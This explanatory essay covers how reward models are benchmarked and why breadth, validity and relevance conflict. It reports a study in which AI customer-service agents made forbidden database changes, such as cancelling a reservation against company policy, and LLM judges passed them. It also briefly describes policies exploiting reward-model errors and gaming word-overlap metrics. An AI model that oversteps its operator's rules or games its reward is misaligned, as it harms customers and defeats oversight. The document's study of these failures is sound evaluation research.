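# Balancing breadth, validity and relevance in benchmarks for reward models

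## What reward models do and how they are tested

A reward model scores how good a response to a prompt is, or picks the best of several responses. The responses come from a language model, known as the policy. Developers use the scores to train the policy or to choose among its answers after training.

Developers use reward models because nobody can write down a formula for a helpful or well-argued answer, but most people can say which of two answers they prefer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) relies on such judgments. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) divides it into three steps: people judge outputs of the policy (the model being trained), developers fit a reward model that imitates those judgments, and an optimiser adjusts the policy so that its outputs get high scores. The reward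 model replaces the people in the third step, so its mistakes pass into the policy.

### From preferences to scores

The raw material is a set of preference pairs. Each pair has a prompt $x$, a response that an annotator chose and a response that the annotator rejected. The usual way to get from pairs to scores is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. If $r(x,y)$ is the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$, the probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

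$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

Training adjusts the reward model's parameters to make the choices in the data as probable as possible, by minimising the average of $-\log P(\text{chosen} \succ \text{rejected} \mid x)$ over all pairs.

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with scores from an openly available reward model. The prompt is about Schrödinger's cat. One response correctly explains that the cat illustrates quantum superposition, and scores 4.48. A second response replaces "superposition" with "entanglement", which makes it false, and scores 4.47. A third repeats the error, adds a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics, and scores 4.66. If these are read as Bradley-Terry scores, the correct response has a 50.25% chance of being preferred to the one-word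 error (a gap of 0.01) and a 45.5% chance of being preferred to the longer wrong answer (a gap of −0.18).

The formula depends only on the difference between scores. Adding 10 to all three scores would not change either probability, so a score of 4.48 means nothing by itself. The training objective also never compares responses to different prompts, which is why most tests of reward models compare responses to the same prompt.

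### What developers do with the scores

In best-of-N sampling, the policy writes N responses to a prompt, the reward model scores each, and the user gets the one with the highest score. This does not change the policy's weights, as Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) point out in *RewardBench 2*, their paper on a reward model benchmark. A bad reward model can therefore only make a poor choice among responses the policy would have written anyway.

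Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a reinforcement learning algorithm that updates the policy itself. During training, the policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and PPO makes high-scoring responses more likely, usually with a penalty for moving far from the starting model. The responses change as the policy does, so the reward model can end up scoring text unlike its own training data.

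Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a policy without a separate reward model in the loop. It uses fixed pairs of chosen and rejected responses to increase the policy's probability of producing the chosen response relative to the rejected one. A reward model can still be used beforehand to label which response in each pair is the chosen one.

Data filtering uses the same principle as best-of-N to build a training set. Developers sample many responses to existing prompts, rank them with a reward model, and keep the best for further training. Malik and colleagues cite the papers on Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 models as examples.

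### Scalar and generative reward models

The reward models described so far are scalar, meaning that they take in text and output a single number. Developers typically build one by adding a small final layer to a language model so that it outputs a score instead of the next word. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, call this the discriminative design and criticize it for giving a score without reasons. A policy trained with DPO can also serve as a scalar reward model. Its score for a response is proportional to the logarithm of the ratio of the response's probability under the trained policy to its probability under the model from which training started.

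A generative reward model keeps the language model's ability to produce text and uses it to write out reasons before giving a verdict, which may be a rating or a choice between responses. Researchers often call such a model an LLM judge. Pan and colleagues also call a model generative if it skips the written critique and uses the probability of a token such as "yes" as the score. Writing out reasons takes more computation than producing a single number, but a developer can read them to see where a judgment appears to have gone wrong.

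### Testing the evaluator

Meta-evaluation means testing an evaluator, here a reward model, against more trustworthy labels or outcomes. For a reward model used in RLHF, the outcome that ultimately matters is the quality of the trained policy. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) calls this the ultimate test but explains that hardly anyone can run it routinely, because each candidate reward model would need a full training run and an evaluation of the resulting policy. Casper and colleagues note that the test is also noisy, since the result depends on the training algorithm, the computing budget and many other settings unrelated to the reward model.

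A benchmark is an inexpensive, indirect way to test a reward model. It consists of prompts with prewritten responses, one of which has already been judged the best. One item in RewardBench 2 gives a triangle with angles of 27°, 73° and 80° and asks what kind of triangle it is. The preferred response works through the angles and concludes that the triangle is acute and scalene. The three rejected responses call it obtuse, and two of them give as their reason that 80° is more than 90°. The reward model passes the item if it gives the preferred response the highest of the four scores.

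Accuracy is the share of items passed:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{\text{number of items on which the labelled best response scores highest}}{\text{number of items}}$$

A win by 0.01 counts as much as a win by 10. However, accuracy does depend on how a benchmark groups its responses. In the Schrödinger's cat example, the right response scored 4.48 and the two wrong ones scored 4.47 and 4.66. If the benchmark treats these as two separate pairs, the reward model passes one and fails the other, for an accuracy of 50%. If the benchmark treats them as a single item with one right and two wrong responses, the model fails it and has an accuracy of zero.

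Chance accuracy also depends on how many responses each item contains. A scorer that assigns random scores is equally likely to rank any response first, so on average it passes half of the items with two responses and a quarter of those with four. The rate for four responses is higher than the one-eighth that three independent coin tosses would give, because all three comparisons use the best response's score. If that score is high, the response will probably win all three.

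Accuracy should therefore be reported with the score expected from random guessing. Guessing between two responses gives 50%, so a reward model that scores 70% is 40% of the way from chance to a perfect score, (70 − 50)/(100 − 50). With four responses, guessing gives 25%, so the same score is 60% of the way, (70 − 25)/(100 − 25).

Scalar models score each response separately, so the test procedure is the same however many responses an item has. For a generative model, the tester has to decide what to ask, and the score depends partly on that decision. *Beyond Rubrics*, a 2026 paper on LLM judges, describes one common procedure for RewardBench 2, in which the judge gets the prompt and all four responses and picks the best. The responses are shuffled because their order can affect the judge's verdict. Malik and colleagues also tried asking for a separate rating of each response, and reported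 whichever of the two procedures worked better for each model.

### How the benchmarks came about

Meta-evaluation is older than RLHF. In *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, Gehrmann (2025) traces its popularity in language research to machine translation, where a yearly shared task tested automatic quality metrics from 2007 on. Some metrics tested this way later served as training rewards, as BLEURT did in 2020 and 2021. According to Gehrmann, the researchers who developed RLHF adopted little of this practice. Early RLHF work often reported no separate test of the reward model, and as late as 2023 Casper and colleagues wrote that reward models were typically evaluated indirectly, by training a policy on the reward model and judging the policy's outputs. When developers tested reward models directly, they tended to reuse held-out parts of old preference datasets. Annotators had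 disagreed so often in those datasets that accuracy could not rise much above 60 to 70%, according to *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024).

RewardBench appeared in March 2024, and its developers presented it as the first toolkit for benchmarking reward models. It has 2,985 prompts on chat, safety and reasoning, each with one chosen and one rejected response. Where possible, the choice has a verifiable reason, such as a bug or a false statement in the rejected response. Five successors came out in October 2024 alone, including RM-Bench, the multilingual M-RewardBench, and Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), which Frick and colleagues built from user votes and automatically checked answers. RewardBench 2 followed in June 2025, with new prompts from real users and mostly four responses per item. Other benchmarks have a narrower scope. The survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025)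 lists several, including ProcessBench and PRMBench, for reward models that score each step of a mathematical solution instead of the whole. Specialised benchmarks from 2026 include *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026) for long research reports, *PRIMEAPE* (2026) for judges working in many languages, and *PADMÉ* (2026) for evaluators of AI agents.

### What a good benchmark needs

Gehrmann writes that tests of reward models have to "strike a balance of breadth, validity, and relevance". A benchmark can have one of these properties without the others.

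A benchmark's breadth is the number of domains (kinds of task, such as mathematics or safety), prompt types and response types it covers. RMB, another October 2024 benchmark, is broad. It has 49 scenarios, 37 for helpfulness and 12 for harmlessness, according to *RM-R1* (2025). RewardMATH, from the same month, is deliberately narrow and contains only mathematics problems.

Construct validity is the degree to which a score reflects the quality it is named after, rather than an unrelated property such as length or style. The idea comes from psychological testing, where nobody can observe a trait such as extraversion directly. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies two classic signs of it to language models. Several tests of mathematical reasoning, for example, should broadly agree with one another and agree less with tests of something else. RM-Bench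 has a good claim to construct validity in chat, code and mathematics, because the same language model writes the right and the wrong response and each comes in three matched styles. The claim is much weaker for the mathematics pairs in the original RewardBench. According to *AceMath* (2024), the correct solutions there are human-written and tend to be shorter and less detailed than the wrong ones, which come from GPT-4. A reward model could therefore do well by favouring short solutions, without checking any mathematics. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks and found that only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence of construct validity.

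A benchmark's relevance is how closely its prompts, its responses and the way it uses scores match the reward model's intended use. PPE is highly relevant to training a general chat assistant because it contains real users' votes on real prompts, along with repeated samples from a single model like those a reward model has to rank during training. The easiest chat items in RewardBench are less relevant because they pair a response from GPT-4 Turbo with one from Alpaca 7B, a far weaker model. In best-of-N or PPO, all the candidates come from one policy, so gaps that wide will be rare. Somebody who wants a reward model for medical summaries would learn little from chat votes, even those of real users.

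Testers judge relevance by looking at whether a benchmark's items resemble the job. Predictive validity, which can be measured, is how well benchmark scores forecast downstream results, meaning the quality of the answers obtained when a reward model is used for selection or training. To measure it, a tester scores several reward models on the benchmark, puts each to use, and checks whether the ones with higher scores led to better answers. PPE has direct evidence of this kind, because Frick and colleagues trained policies on several reward models and considered how people voted on the results when choosing their metrics. RewardBench had no such evidence when it came out, and Lambert and colleagues wrote in their conclusion that correlating its scores with usefulness in RLHF was a crucial next step.

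## Why the three aims conflict more for reward models than for single-task metrics

Breadth, validity and relevance compete in any benchmark because items and labels cost money. Gehrmann argues that the competition is worse for reward models because of the range of tasks they have to judge. A single-task metric, such as one for machine translation, also scores generated text and should agree with human judgment, but it only has to do so for one task.

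### What a translation metric has to do

CometKiwi is a translation metric that takes a source sentence and its translation and outputs one number for quality. Rei, Treviso and colleagues (2022) first trained it on 657,000 translations in 24 language pairs, each with a human quality rating, and then fine-tuned it on further ratings.

Testing a translation metric is fairly simple because the input always has the same form and people can rate every translation on the same scale. *A Preference-driven Paradigm for Enhanced Translation with Large Language Models* (Zhu, Trenous and colleagues, 2024) presents MAPLE, a dataset for which annotators looked at several translations of a sentence side by side and scored each from 1 to 6. A tester who wants more data can add sentences without redefining quality.

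Breadth still matters, because a metric can agree with human ratings more closely for some language pairs than for others. The correlation between the final CometKiwi system's scores and human ratings ranged from 0.38 for English to Japanese to 0.87 for Romanian to English. But someone who only translates from Romanian can ignore the English to Japanese result.

### Four causes of conflict

During PPO training, the reward model has to score answers in every domain the developer wants the policy to learn, including domains where the reward model is a poor judge. So the developer can't safely leave a domain out of the benchmark while keeping it in training.

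*M-RewardBench* (Gureja, Miranda and colleagues, 2024) shows that a reward model's average score can hide large differences between languages. It translated RewardBench into 23 languages and tested 25 reward models. URM Llama 3.1 8B averaged 76.2% accuracy, but scored 79.8% in Spanish and 64.0% in Hebrew. On ordinary chat, its accuracy was 20.8 points lower on the translated items than in English, while GPT-4 Turbo's was only 1.6 points lower. A developer who trains a policy in Hebrew needs Hebrew items, and on a fixed budget these leave less money for everything else.

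**Different domains need different standards for judging responses.** A mathematics answer is correct or incorrect. The quality of a poem depends on what readers prefer. Whether a chatbot should refuse a request depends on its developer's policy, and people may well prefer the answer that the policy forbids.

Gureja and colleagues asked native speakers of Hindi, Indonesian and Spanish to choose between responses in the translated benchmark. Most disagreements with the original labels came from safety items where an annotator had chosen a helpful but harmful response over a refusal. The researchers treated these choices as errors, talked to the annotators and updated the labels. After they had also removed bad translations, agreement in Spanish rose from 80% to 98%. Updating the labels is reasonable if the items are meant to test compliance with a safety policy, but the new labels shouldn't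 count as evidence of what these people preferred.

In a reward model benchmark, evidence that the mathematics labels are valid doesn't show that the chat or safety labels are valid too. Each domain added for breadth can therefore bring a new validity problem. MAPLE's ratings don't have this problem because they all measure the same thing.

Some reward models score several qualities separately and then combine the scores into one number. ArmoRM, which the LessWrong post *Do reward models encode what their labels claim* examines, scores 19 qualities, including honesty, safety and coherence, and weights them according to the task. A tester who sees only that the final score is wrong can't tell whether a component score or a weight caused the error.

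**The policy changes in response to the reward model's scores.** A benchmark's prewritten responses may resemble the policy's at the start of PPO but not later on. The developer can restore relevance by testing on fresh responses from the policy, but such a test fits one policy at one stage of its training, so other developers may learn little from it. Responses from many models give more breadth, but fewer of them resemble what any one policy writes. This mismatch is one reason a reward model with high benchmark accuracy can still suffer from overoptimisation, in which training keeps raising the score while true quality stops improving or declines.

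**Organisations disagree about which responses are good.** If a user asks for the maximum safe dose of a painkiller, a hospital may want its assistant to answer precisely, while a company that makes homework software for children may want a refusal, so no single label can be right for both. If 20% of a benchmark's items concern safety and an organisation's policy reverses the label on a quarter of those, a reward model that perfectly matched its preferences would score only 95%. A worse model that shared the benchmark's policy could score higher.

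Gehrmann concludes that reward models of this kind are inherently not comparable, which calls the use of general benchmarks into question. This seems right for refusals and offensive content but too strong for mathematics, where the correct answer doesn't depend on the company. Gureja and colleagues class both safety and reasoning as categories with objective, verifiable answers, but nobody can verify a safety answer until someone has chosen a policy.

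### Gehrmann's two experiments

Gehrmann ran two small experiments to show that researchers working on reward models and on metrics should test their models on each other's benchmarks. The results also bear on whether a general-purpose evaluator is as good at a single task as one built for that task.

The translation experiment used pairs that Gureja and colleagues had made from MAPLE, which has five translations of each source sentence. For the easy pairs, they matched the best-rated translation with the worst. For the hard pairs, they picked two of the remaining three with similar ratings, though at least half a point apart. There are 100 hard pairs in each of four translation directions. The evaluator has to pick the translation that people rated higher, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. Gehrmann compared CometKiwi, which has 550 million parameters, with GPT-4o and the multilingual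 model Aya Expanse 32B, the two models in M-RewardBench with the highest average accuracy on the hard pairs.

| Accuracy on hard pairs (%) | GPT-4o | Aya Expanse 32B | CometKiwi |
|---|---|---|---|
| German to English | 71 | 62 | 59 |
| English to German | 61 | 69 | 68 |
| Chinese to English | 77 | 76 | 59 |
| English to Chinese | 80 | 79 | 86 |
| Average | 72.3 | 71.5 | 68.0 |

Gehrmann emphasises the translations out of English, where CometKiwi comes first on Chinese and almost ties with Aya on German. This is impressive for a three-year-old model about one-sixtieth of Aya's size. However, its six-point lead over GPT-4o on Chinese could easily be chance. With 100 pairs, the standard error is about 3.5 points for CometKiwi's 86% accuracy ($\sqrt{0.86 \times 0.14 / 100}$) and 4 points for GPT-4o's 80%. Llama 3.1 70B and Gemma 2 9B, which Gehrmann left out of the comparison, both scored 85%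 in this direction.

However, the largest gap in the table is from Chinese to English, where CometKiwi is 18 points behind GPT-4o. This may be because the direct quality ratings used to fine-tune CometKiwi covered English to German and English to Chinese but neither reverse direction. The experiment shows that a small dedicated metric can keep up with much larger general models on part of its own task, but not that dedicated metrics are better at judging translations overall.

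More recent results favour general models, at least when they are given a lot of task-specific design. Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompts*, had professional linguists mark errors in English–Russian translations, then tested how often various evaluators picked the better of two translations. xCOMET-XXL, a dedicated metric, was right 58.3% of the time. The best set-up, which merges the verdicts of three language models, reached 69.3%, and a human expert reached 75.3%. But with simpler prompts based on earlier work and on annotation guidelines, GPT-5.4 scored between 53.7% and 60.0%, about the same as the dedicated metric.

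Gehrmann's other experiment used *SEAHORSE* (Clark and colleagues, 2023), a dataset of human ratings of about 96,000 summaries in six languages. Annotators judged, among other things, attribution, meaning whether all the information in a summary comes from the source article. Clark and colleagues also trained a metric on these ratings. Gehrmann gave several language models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, the annotators' instructions and asked for a yes or no on each summary. The trained metric correlated at 0.59 with the human ratings, against 0.42 to 0.50 for the language models.

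This looks like a clear win for the dedicated metric, but the comparison has several problems:

- Gehrmann had the data for only 7,793 of the 18,330 test summaries. The figure of 0.59 is the same as the one Clark and colleagues give for their full test set, so the scores probably come from different items.
- The dedicated metric outputs a continuous score, while the language models could only answer yes or no. If scores follow a bell curve and relate linearly to the ratings, cutting them into yes and no at the midpoint multiplies the correlation by about 0.8. That would reduce 0.59 to 0.47, which is within the language models' range. The real loss is probably smaller because a trained classifier's scores tend to bunch near 0 and 1.
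- Two human annotators agreed on attribution only 73% of the time. The language models matched the human label 70% to 74% of the time, so they did about as well as a second annotator would. The dedicated metric may have gained some of its lead by learning these annotators' habits.

Gehrmann's own conclusion is cautious. He writes that it remains unclear whether language model judges have caught up with dedicated metrics on this task.

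Both experiments support the case for breadth, because neither a model's size nor its general ability reliably predicted its accuracy in a particular domain. Gehrmann also points to MetaMetrics, which combines metrics and scored highly both in a translation metrics competition and on RewardBench, but with a different model for each. The experiments did not test the other causes, because the general evaluators were prompted language models and nobody used their scores to train a policy or select its answers.

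### Ranking responses and ranking systems

Researchers test metrics at two levels. A segment-level test checks whether a metric correctly ranks individual outputs, such as two translations of the same sentence. A system-level test averages the metric's scores over many outputs from each translation system and checks whether those averages rank the systems correctly.

Ranking systems is often much easier than judging individual outputs. Suppose system A translates 600 sentences better than system B, and B translates another 400 better than A. A metric that picks the better translation 60% of the time will favour A on 520 sentences on average (600 × 0.6 + 400 × 0.4). If its errors are independent, it will rank A above B about 90% of the time. Averaging cancels most random errors, but it can't remove a consistent bias, such as a preference for one system's style.

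Averaging does less to reduce the effect of a reward model's errors than those of a single-task metric. In best-of-N sampling, the user receives one response to one prompt, and a reward model with 60% accuracy would pick the worse of two responses 40% of the time. PPO averages over many responses, but the policy can learn to exploit any consistent error. A benchmark for reward models therefore needs trustworthy labels for individual responses in every domain, whereas a benchmark for ranking translation systems can use noisier labels.

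The level of evaluation also affects which evaluator looks best. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie et al., 2025) reports that, in a competition between translation evaluators, large language models did well at the system level, but older metrics that compare each translation with a human reference beat them at the segment level. Similarly, a developer who chose a reward model by its ability to rank chatbots could end up with one that is worse at judging individual responses.

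Gehrmann claims that reward model benchmarks such as RewardBench 2 are closer to system-level tests, and that this may help explain why their scores often fail to predict training results. This classification is doubtful because, by his own definition, a test that ranks individual outputs is segment-level, and RewardBench 2 has the reward model rank four responses to the same prompt. The benchmark averages over items, but it never averages the scores of one system's responses to compare that system with another.

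His underlying complaint is that accuracy doesn't measure calibration, meaning whether the size of a score difference reflects the size of the difference in quality. This is true whatever the test is called. A reward model might score a response 5 points higher for a slightly nicer style and only 0.1 points higher for correcting a factual error. Its accuracy on these two comparisons would be perfect, but PPO would push the policy much harder towards style than towards facts. Calibration matters less for best-of-N, which uses only the order of the scores.

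### Where the contrast is too simple

Experts don't agree that well on translation quality, which has so far counted as a single, settled construct. Popov and colleagues collected separate judgments of accuracy (whether a translation keeps the meaning) and fluency (whether it reads well). When they compared one expert's rankings with those of two others, agreement was 67.3% on accuracy and 70.0% on fluency.

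Summary quality is even harder to define. Clark and colleagues split it into six questions, and pairwise agreement between annotators ranged from 97% on whether a summary avoids repetition to 68% on whether it captures the main ideas. Summaries that do better on one quality can also do worse on another. PaLM, a large language model given just one example, often copied the start of the article. Annotators found 71% of its summaries fully attributable, compared with 54% of the human-written ones, but they found a smaller share of its summaries comprehensible than of the human-written ones. Clark and colleagues also tried their metrics on another summarisation dataset, whose definitions of "quality" and "informativeness" matched none of their six questions exactly.

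A single-task metric can also have serious validity problems, but its developers can concentrate on one set of disputes. Developers of a general reward model face disputes about summaries and translations as well as code, advice, jokes and refusals.

Breadth and validity also support each other in one sense. *AutoMetrics* (Ryan, Zhang et al., 2025) uses the term content validity for whether a metric represents the construct it is supposed to measure. If a benchmark is meant to measure general response quality but contains only mathematics problems, its score is invalid for that purpose, however good the problems are. Adding domains makes it more valid. The same problems would work well in a benchmark meant to measure only mathematical correctness. Breadth therefore conflicts with validity only in practice, because measuring general quality requires many domains, and each domain needs its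 own good labels.

The same conflict affects general language model judges that nobody uses for training. Ryan and colleagues gave one such judge, Qwen3-32B, the human annotators' instructions for each of five tasks. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. The judge reached 0.334 on the helpfulness of chat responses but only 0.025 on whether programmers accepted a suggested piece of code. Part of this gap may come from the labels, because a programmer can reject good code for many reasons. Even so, a test of a general judge has to cover many domains and several kinds of ground truth.

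The policy that a single-task metric scores can also change. Gehrmann recounts that when researchers trained language models on older metrics that counted overlapping words, the models learned to produce the relevant words in text that wasn't fluent. The problem persists in translation competitions. According to *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025), some competitors may have optimised their systems with the same kinds of language model judges that the organisers used for the ranking, which could inflate their scores. The organisers still consider human evaluation indispensable.

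### Which causes are specific to reward models

Comparing three uses of an evaluator separates the effect of generality from the effect of training:

| Cause of conflict | General judge, used only to evaluate | Single-task metric, used for training | General reward model, used for training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very varied prompts | Yes, but the user can narrow them | No | Yes |
| Several kinds of truth | Yes | Rarely | Yes |
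| Standards differ between organisations | Yes | Sometimes | Yes |
| Outputs change in response to scores | No | Yes | Yes |

The combination of all four causes is specific to general reward models, though each cause also occurs elsewhere. The first three come from generality and the last from optimisation. The policy can change its responses in every domain during the same training run, so the tester has to keep many different kinds of item relevant at once.

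A developer can avoid part of this conflict by making the reward model less general. Ryan and colleagues built metrics for particular tasks from fewer than 100 human ratings each, and found that one of them worked as well as an automatically checkable reward when they used it to improve an AI system. Gehrmann notes that in mathematics, developers can often compare the final answer with a known solution, so the reward model has a much smaller role. The conflict is greatest for the remaining tasks, such as open-ended chat and advice, where developers can't check answers automatically and organisations may disagree about which answer is best.

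## Deciding what the benchmark must support

Testers should write down the conclusion they hope to draw before they choose or build a benchmark. For reward models, it can take this form:

> Among these reward models, for this policy, this algorithm and these prompts, a higher score means a better result.

Filling in the details turns a vague belief that one reward model is better into a claim that evidence could refute. "These reward models" might be five strong candidates, and a benchmark that only separates strong models from weak ones would not help to compare them. "A better result" might mean more code that passes its tests or fewer support tickets that customers reopen, and a reward model can improve one without the other. The claim also needs to state a minimum lead, since a lead of half a point may be noise. According to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, only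 16% of the benchmark articles that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

The claim a benchmark must support should be as narrow as the decision allows. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) starts from the premise that stronger claims need more evidence. A team with one product, for example, doesn't need to know which reward model is best in general.

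People who test reward models can check such a claim more directly than many other evaluators. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) leaves out criterion validity, meaning agreement with an accepted standard, because none exists for the behaviours it covers. For a reward model, the downstream result is the standard, though measuring it takes a lot of resources.

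### What each use requires

Robotics researchers face a similar problem with progress rewards, which score a robot's progress through a task. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) separates tests of these scores by use. Picking the best of several attempts requires only correct comparisons, so success at it doesn't show that the scores are meaningful in absolute terms. Training a robot by trial and error requires frequent, stable feedback. Scoring a fixed dataset requires sensible scores for failed and partial attempts as well as successful ones. These uses roughly match best-of-N, PPO and DPO labelling, although DPO needs only a ranking of responses, while robot datasets often need a numerical score for each attempt.

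| Use | Prompts | Responses | Errors that matter most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | What users will ask | N samples from the deployed policy | A bad response that outscores every good one |
| PPO | The training prompts | Samples from several stages of training | Consistent errors and score gaps of the wrong size |
| DPO labelling | The prompts in the dataset | The pairs that need labels | Reversed labels, especially if they follow a pattern |
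| Comparing recipes | Many domains, new to every candidate | Responses from many models | Errors that hide or imitate a difference between recipes |

Best-of-N sampling keeps only the highest-scoring response, so mistakes in ordering the lower-ranked responses don't matter, but a single bad response with an inflated score can be selected over all the good ones. Suppose 1% of the policy's responses have a flaw that makes the reward model score them above any good response. The chance that N independent samples include at least one of them is $1 - 0.99^N$, which is 4% for N = 4, 15% for N = 16 and 47% for N = 64. A test with four responses per prompt would therefore greatly underestimate how often this reward model selects a bad response at N = 64.

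Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, set out how the size of a score gap affects PPO training. The algorithm weights each update by the response's advantage, which is how far its reward exceeds a baseline. PPO usually learns the baseline with a second model. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used alternative, instead samples a group of $G$ responses to the same prompt and compares each reward $r_i$ with the rest of the group:

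$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

If three of four responses score 1.0 and the fourth scores 1.1, GRPO gives the fourth an advantage of 1.73 (using the population standard deviation). The advantage would be the same if the fourth had scored 11, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the scores. A trivial gap between equally good answers can therefore produce as strong a training signal as a large gap, so a test for GRPO should include prompts with several equally good responses.

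RewardBench 2 includes a domain called Ties, made up of questions that have several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. Part of the Ties score depends on whether the gap in reward between right and wrong answers exceeds the spread among the right ones. This is a sensible check for groups that mix right and wrong answers, but when every sampled answer is right, GRPO scales up even a small spread in their rewards.

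The policy's responses change during training, so PPO users should also test the final system. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends doing this with held-out human judgments, adversarial prompts and safety tests, no matter how high the reward is.

DPO labelling is easier to test because the pairs don't change. A tester can take a random sample of the pairs, have people label them, and count how often the reward model agrees. Standard DPO uses only the label, so a pair with a score gap of 0.01 counts as much as one with a gap of 10, unless the developer discards close pairs first. As in PPO, a consistent error, such as a preference for longer answers, does more harm than random mistakes.

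The choice of labeller can make a large difference to the trained policy. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) compared labels from different sources by using each to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with DPO. The average win rate on the chat benchmarks Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval was 37.7% with a plain LLM judge, 42.2% with ArmoRM, 47.1% with a Skywork reward model and 48.8% with the best of the paper's own reward models. These results support a claim about chat but provide little evidence about, for example, debugging.

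Comparing training recipes is a different use of a benchmark because the developer may never deploy the reward models being tested. Malik and colleagues advise PPO users to copy the recipe of a high-scoring reward model instead of using the finished model, partly because a reward model often trains a policy badly when the two come from different base models. They trained many reward models, varying the base model, preference data and training settings. Data from the Skywork project helped most with safety and keeping to the topic, data from the Tulu project helped with factual accuracy, and a mixture had the best average score on every base model.

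In mathematics, the base model mattered more than the data. Reward models built on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model beat those built on 70-billion-parameter Llama models. Anyone comparing datasets should therefore hold the base model fixed and look at each domain separately.

Comparing training recipes also requires new prompts. Malik and colleagues found that scores on RewardBench and RewardBench 2 agreed less closely for models trained elsewhere than for models they had trained themselves. They took this as a possible sign that developers had tuned their models to the older benchmark.

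### Defining the quality before collecting items

The hardest part of the claim to define is usually "a better result". In *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2024) distinguish four levels of measurement: a background concept, such as good customer service; an explicit definition of it; an instrument, such as a set of test items with scoring rules; and the measurements. They argue that machine learning researchers tend to go straight from the background concept to the instrument. The people who write and label the items then have to decide what the concept means for each item, and they may not all agree.

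A study of customer service agents shows that the definition can decide whether an agent passes or fails. In tau2-bench, an AI agent handles requests from a simulated customer of an airline or a shop, using tools that can change a database. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) describes an episode in which a customer asks to cancel a reservation. Company policy forbids this, but the agent cancels it anyway and the conversation ends politely. An LLM judge that read the transcript passed the episode, but the benchmark's own scoring, which compares the final database with the correct one, failed it.

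Im split success into three questions:

- Task: did the agent handle the request correctly, or properly refuse it?
- Policy: did it comply with the company's rules?
- Commitment: did it change the database when a change was due, and only then?

The study ran two agent models on 90 tasks in four set-ups with different safeguards, three times per combination, for 2,160 episodes. Im and a colleague answered the three questions for 120 of these without seeing any automatic verdict. Besides native scoring and the judge, Im tested two more evaluators. One was the same judge with the policy document in its prompt, and the other was a simple rule that checks whether the database changed in a task that called for a change. The table shows how often each evaluator's verdict matched the human answers, weighted to represent all the episodes.

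| Agreement with human labels (%) | Task | Policy | Commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native scoring | 81.8 | 65.3 | 75.8 |
| LLM judge | 58.4 | 67.2 | 57.5 |
| LLM judge with policy document | 62.2 | 67.1 | 60.0 |
| Database change rule | 76.6 | 59.5 | 70.8 |
| Always answering "yes" | 56.8 | 68.8 | 55.6 |

The judge was highly consistent, repeating its verdict 98.2% of the time when Im ran it twice on the same episode. But it agreed with native scoring on only 56.2% of episodes and passed 92.3% of those that native scoring failed. Checking only for consistency would have missed this disagreement.

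When judging policy compliance, no evaluator did better than always answering "yes". The annotators agreed on only 65% of episodes at first. Agreement rose to 74% after they decided to judge only whether the final state complied with the policy, but Cohen's κ (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect agreement) was still only 0.31. If two people with the rules in front of them agree this little, the definition needs more work before anyone collects items. Im suggests turning each clause of the policy into a separate check.

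The annotators found 11 forbidden database changes. The judge passed all 11, with or without the policy document. GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger judge, passed six without the document. With the document, it caught all 11 but also rejected 40 of the 55 episodes that the annotators considered correct on all three questions.

The simple rule also caught all 11, but Im counted only episodes with an unexpected change, which is what the rule detects. Of all 53 episodes with a wrong commitment decision, the rule caught 24, native scoring 40, and GPT-5.6 Sol without the policy document 34.

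Nobody trained a policy on these verdicts. If someone had used the original judge to train one, the agent would have earned a reward for each of the 11 forbidden changes.

A definition also helps decide which prompts a benchmark needs. Without safeguards, agents made forbidden changes in 19.3% of airline episodes but 0.8% of retail episodes, perhaps because few retail tasks call for a refusal. A benchmark author who counted forbidden changes as failures would know to include the airline tasks, because retail tasks alone would rarely reveal the problem.

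### What specialised benchmarks gain and give up

RewardBench 2 covers six domains, which makes it suitable for comparing recipes. Someone with one narrow use may get better evidence from a specialised benchmark.

Most reward model benchmarks have responses of tens or hundreds of tokens (words or parts of words). *Long-form RewardBench* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) covers long answers, with preferred responses averaging 3,208 tokens. Its tasks are question answering, answering from retrieved documents, chat, writing and mathematical reasoning.

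Using a more relevant benchmark can change which reward model looks best. URM Llama 3.1 8B is 1.6 points ahead of GPT-4.1 on RewardBench 2 (73.9 against 72.3) but 9.2 points behind it on Long-form RewardBench (65.4 against 74.6). In exchange for this relevance, Long-form RewardBench has no safety or coding domain and no responses under 200 tokens. Its labels are also open to question outside mathematics, where GPT-4o scored the responses and Gemini 2.5 Pro confirmed the choices, so accuracy there measures agreement with those two models.

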